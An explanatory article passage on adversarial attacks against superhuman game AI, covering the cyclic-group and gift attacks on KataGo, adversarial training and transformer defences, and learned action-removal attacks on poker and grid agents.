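In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, called a cyclic group, and the adversary then surrounds that ring.

An ordinary player would notice the danger and save the ring. KataGo has many chances to do so, but the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that KataGo still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after the position is lost. It often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game.

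The table shows how the adversary did as KataGo searched more. The adversary itself always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. More search does help, but the benefit grows far too slowly for it to be a practical defence.

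The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least about 47 percentage points out of a possible 50, assuming both players take each colour equally often. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo.

The attack took substantial computation, about 2,200 days of processor time, or 14% of what KataGo's training had used. Go enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

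### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was handicapped in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, which often differed from the moves its opponents played.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, was much more successful at transferring the attack. He studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

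These human wins are better evidence of a general weakness than the adversary's own results against other programs, because a person can use the strategy without knowing exactly how the program will reply. The adversary network could have memorised long sequences of moves that happen to confuse KataGo.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that adversary against a defended network, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The fine-tuning used 8% as much compute as the defence, and the new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

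They also found an unrelated weakness, the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in an exchange where it needs to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

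Each patch seemed to leave room for another attack, so Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. By the end, it could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds when it used a modest amount of search.

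Tseng and colleagues' other defence was a transformer trained from scratch by self-play. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Theirs reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, and won two of three games against professionals.

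The table shows how new or retrained adversaries did against each defence.

| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
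| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the gift attack and from the cyclic attack that beat its predecessor. Another variant of the cyclic attack still won more than half the games, even though the network searched 16 times as much.

The separately trained adversary is the best test of the nine-round defence, because KataGo had never met it or its immediate ancestors. It started from an early network that did not yet use cyclic attacks, but it still learned one. Its training used less than 5% as much compute as the victim's. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, describes how the adversary first leads KataGo to form pairs of stones with a gap between them. These shapes are normally efficient, but they gradually join into a ring.

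More search made the attack harder. The adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%, and it stopped improving at the higher search level. But the 4% mostly reflects the limits of that one attack. The last adversary of the series, which had trained for much longer, won 42% of its games when KataGo used 16 times as many visits, and it still needed only 26% of its victim's training compute.

The transformer result shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. At 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Transformers might still help in some other form. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer networks as a defence. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as more robust than a convolutional one on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable.

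Human players find the variants of the cyclic attack similar and about equally easy to stop. Pelrine could carry out several of them by hand against the defended programs. None of the programs therefore meets the standard of avoiding blunders that a person would avoid. The defended networks trained on many cyclic positions, but they seem to have learned to handle particular shapes rather than to recognize any ring in danger.

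### Narrow experts and broad training

These programs' losses are strong evidence that great skill in a game does not make an agent hard to exploit, and that training against known attacks may not stop new ones. The losses do not test open-ended learning, because all of the programs play only Go and none trained against a varied population of opponents.

The results do make one argument for variety in training more plausible. Because they rule out convolution as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. A player whose only opponent matches it in strength and way of thinking may have little reason to explore, and can settle on a faulty way of judging which groups are safe. They say their results exposed two gaps, a lack of diversity in training and defences that do not generalise efficiently from one attack to similar ones.

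However, KataGo's training already includes some variety. One network handles many board sizes and several sets of rules, and that did not prevent the weakness. Broader training would help only if the added games made the network learn what it currently gets wrong. A game about surrounding an opponent might do that, but laser tag probably would not.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to train against a much larger collection of attacks. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. Faster searches for weaknesses would therefore help. Samvelyan presents MADRID, the search through starting positions that exposed TiZero's mistakes at football, as a quicker alternative to training an adversary.

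The second suggestion is to replace ordinary self-play with a method such as PSRO, or with regularised self-play of the kind that has worked in Stratego. Such methods might discover the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a Go program of KataGo's strength this way and then attacks it with a new adversary. Czempin and Gleave's results in small games suggest that training against a population of opponents could make an attack harder but not impossible.

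Researchers have since used related methods outside Go. *PoolFlip* (2025) adapts PSRO to a cyber-defence game and trains a defender mostly against the attackers that are hardest for it to beat. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains attacking and defending language models together, and using several defenders made the attacks more diverse.

### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to improve, and the network with the highest confident rating on its training site is a large one added in April 2026. The ratings come from about two million games between KataGo's own networks, which the developers warn may inflate them slightly. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But none of these networks was trained solely to beat another, so a high rating is weak evidence of resistance to a trained adversary.

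In summer 2026, KataGo also gained transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis company, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It does not mention cyclic groups, and the earlier transformer experiment gives no reason to assume the new design handles them correctly. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview with the program's creator, lists cyclic groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. There seem to be no published results from adversaries trained against the 2026 networks, so nobody has measured how much of the weakness remains.

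Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in July 2026, but for different reasons. He lost the first game of the match and won the next two, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He started each game with two extra stones, an advantage of about 17 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. In the second game, he used a large opening pattern to reduce the space in which KataGo could catch up, then protected his lead. He played excellent conventional Go, and the match tested KataGo's strength under a handicap rather than its worst-case performance.

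### When moves disappear

Besides playing strangely, an attacker who controls the environment can take away some of an agent's legal moves, such as the option to raise in poker when the agent holds a particular card. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies this attack on self-play agents. The agent always keeps at least one move and does not know that anyone has interfered.

The attacker learns by trial and error which moves to remove. The agent trains for 500 games under the current restrictions, then the attacker adjusts the restrictions to lower the agent's score. This cycle repeats 20 to 25 times. Kujur compared this with removing moves at random in four versions of Leduc poker, using decks of 6 to 40 cards. The table shows the agent's average result per hand.

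| Situations in which the agent may have to act | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, learned removal hurt the agent's results 4.8 times as much as random removal. Part of such a gap could arise if the learned attacker interfered more often. To check this, Kujur used the smallest version of the game and a different learning algorithm, and had both methods remove moves in the same number of situations. The agent lost 2.32 per hand with learned removal and 1.03 with random removal, so the choice of situations mattered. The attacker did the most damage in situations where the agent often had to decide and a wrong move led to large losses.

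The effect also appeared outside poker. In a chase on a small grid, the prey's average score fell from 0.70 to 0.04 when moves were removed at random, and to −0.58 when a learned policy chose the removals. Permanently removing the move "up" made no difference, because the prey found another route.

Training under the restrictions did not help the agents recover. In Leduc poker, an agent that faced the restrictions only after training lost 0.58 per hand. An agent that continued to train under them lost 2.65, and one that trained under them from the start lost 2.71. These two agents probably lost more because their opponents were training too and learned to exploit their limited choices.

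Some of these losses are unavoidable, however well the agent adapts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can no longer choose paper does best by playing rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, but a perfect opponent still wins an average of 1/3 of a point per game. Removing moves changes the value of the game, and Kujur's results do not separate this unavoidable loss from the loss that a better policy could have prevented. An ordinary opponent also can't remove moves as the attacker does, although a failed motor or a withdrawn software function could have a similar effect.

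Kujur tested two defences that trained agents with randomly removed moves. Making moves randomly unavailable during training reduced the average loss from 2.45 to 1.82, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Training with a collection of fixed random restrictions gave a loss of 2.64, no better than ordinary training. Random variety again seems a poor substitute for practice in the situations an attacker would choose. Kujur suggests protecting the decisions where losing a move does the most harm, for example by giving the agent more than one good option there.
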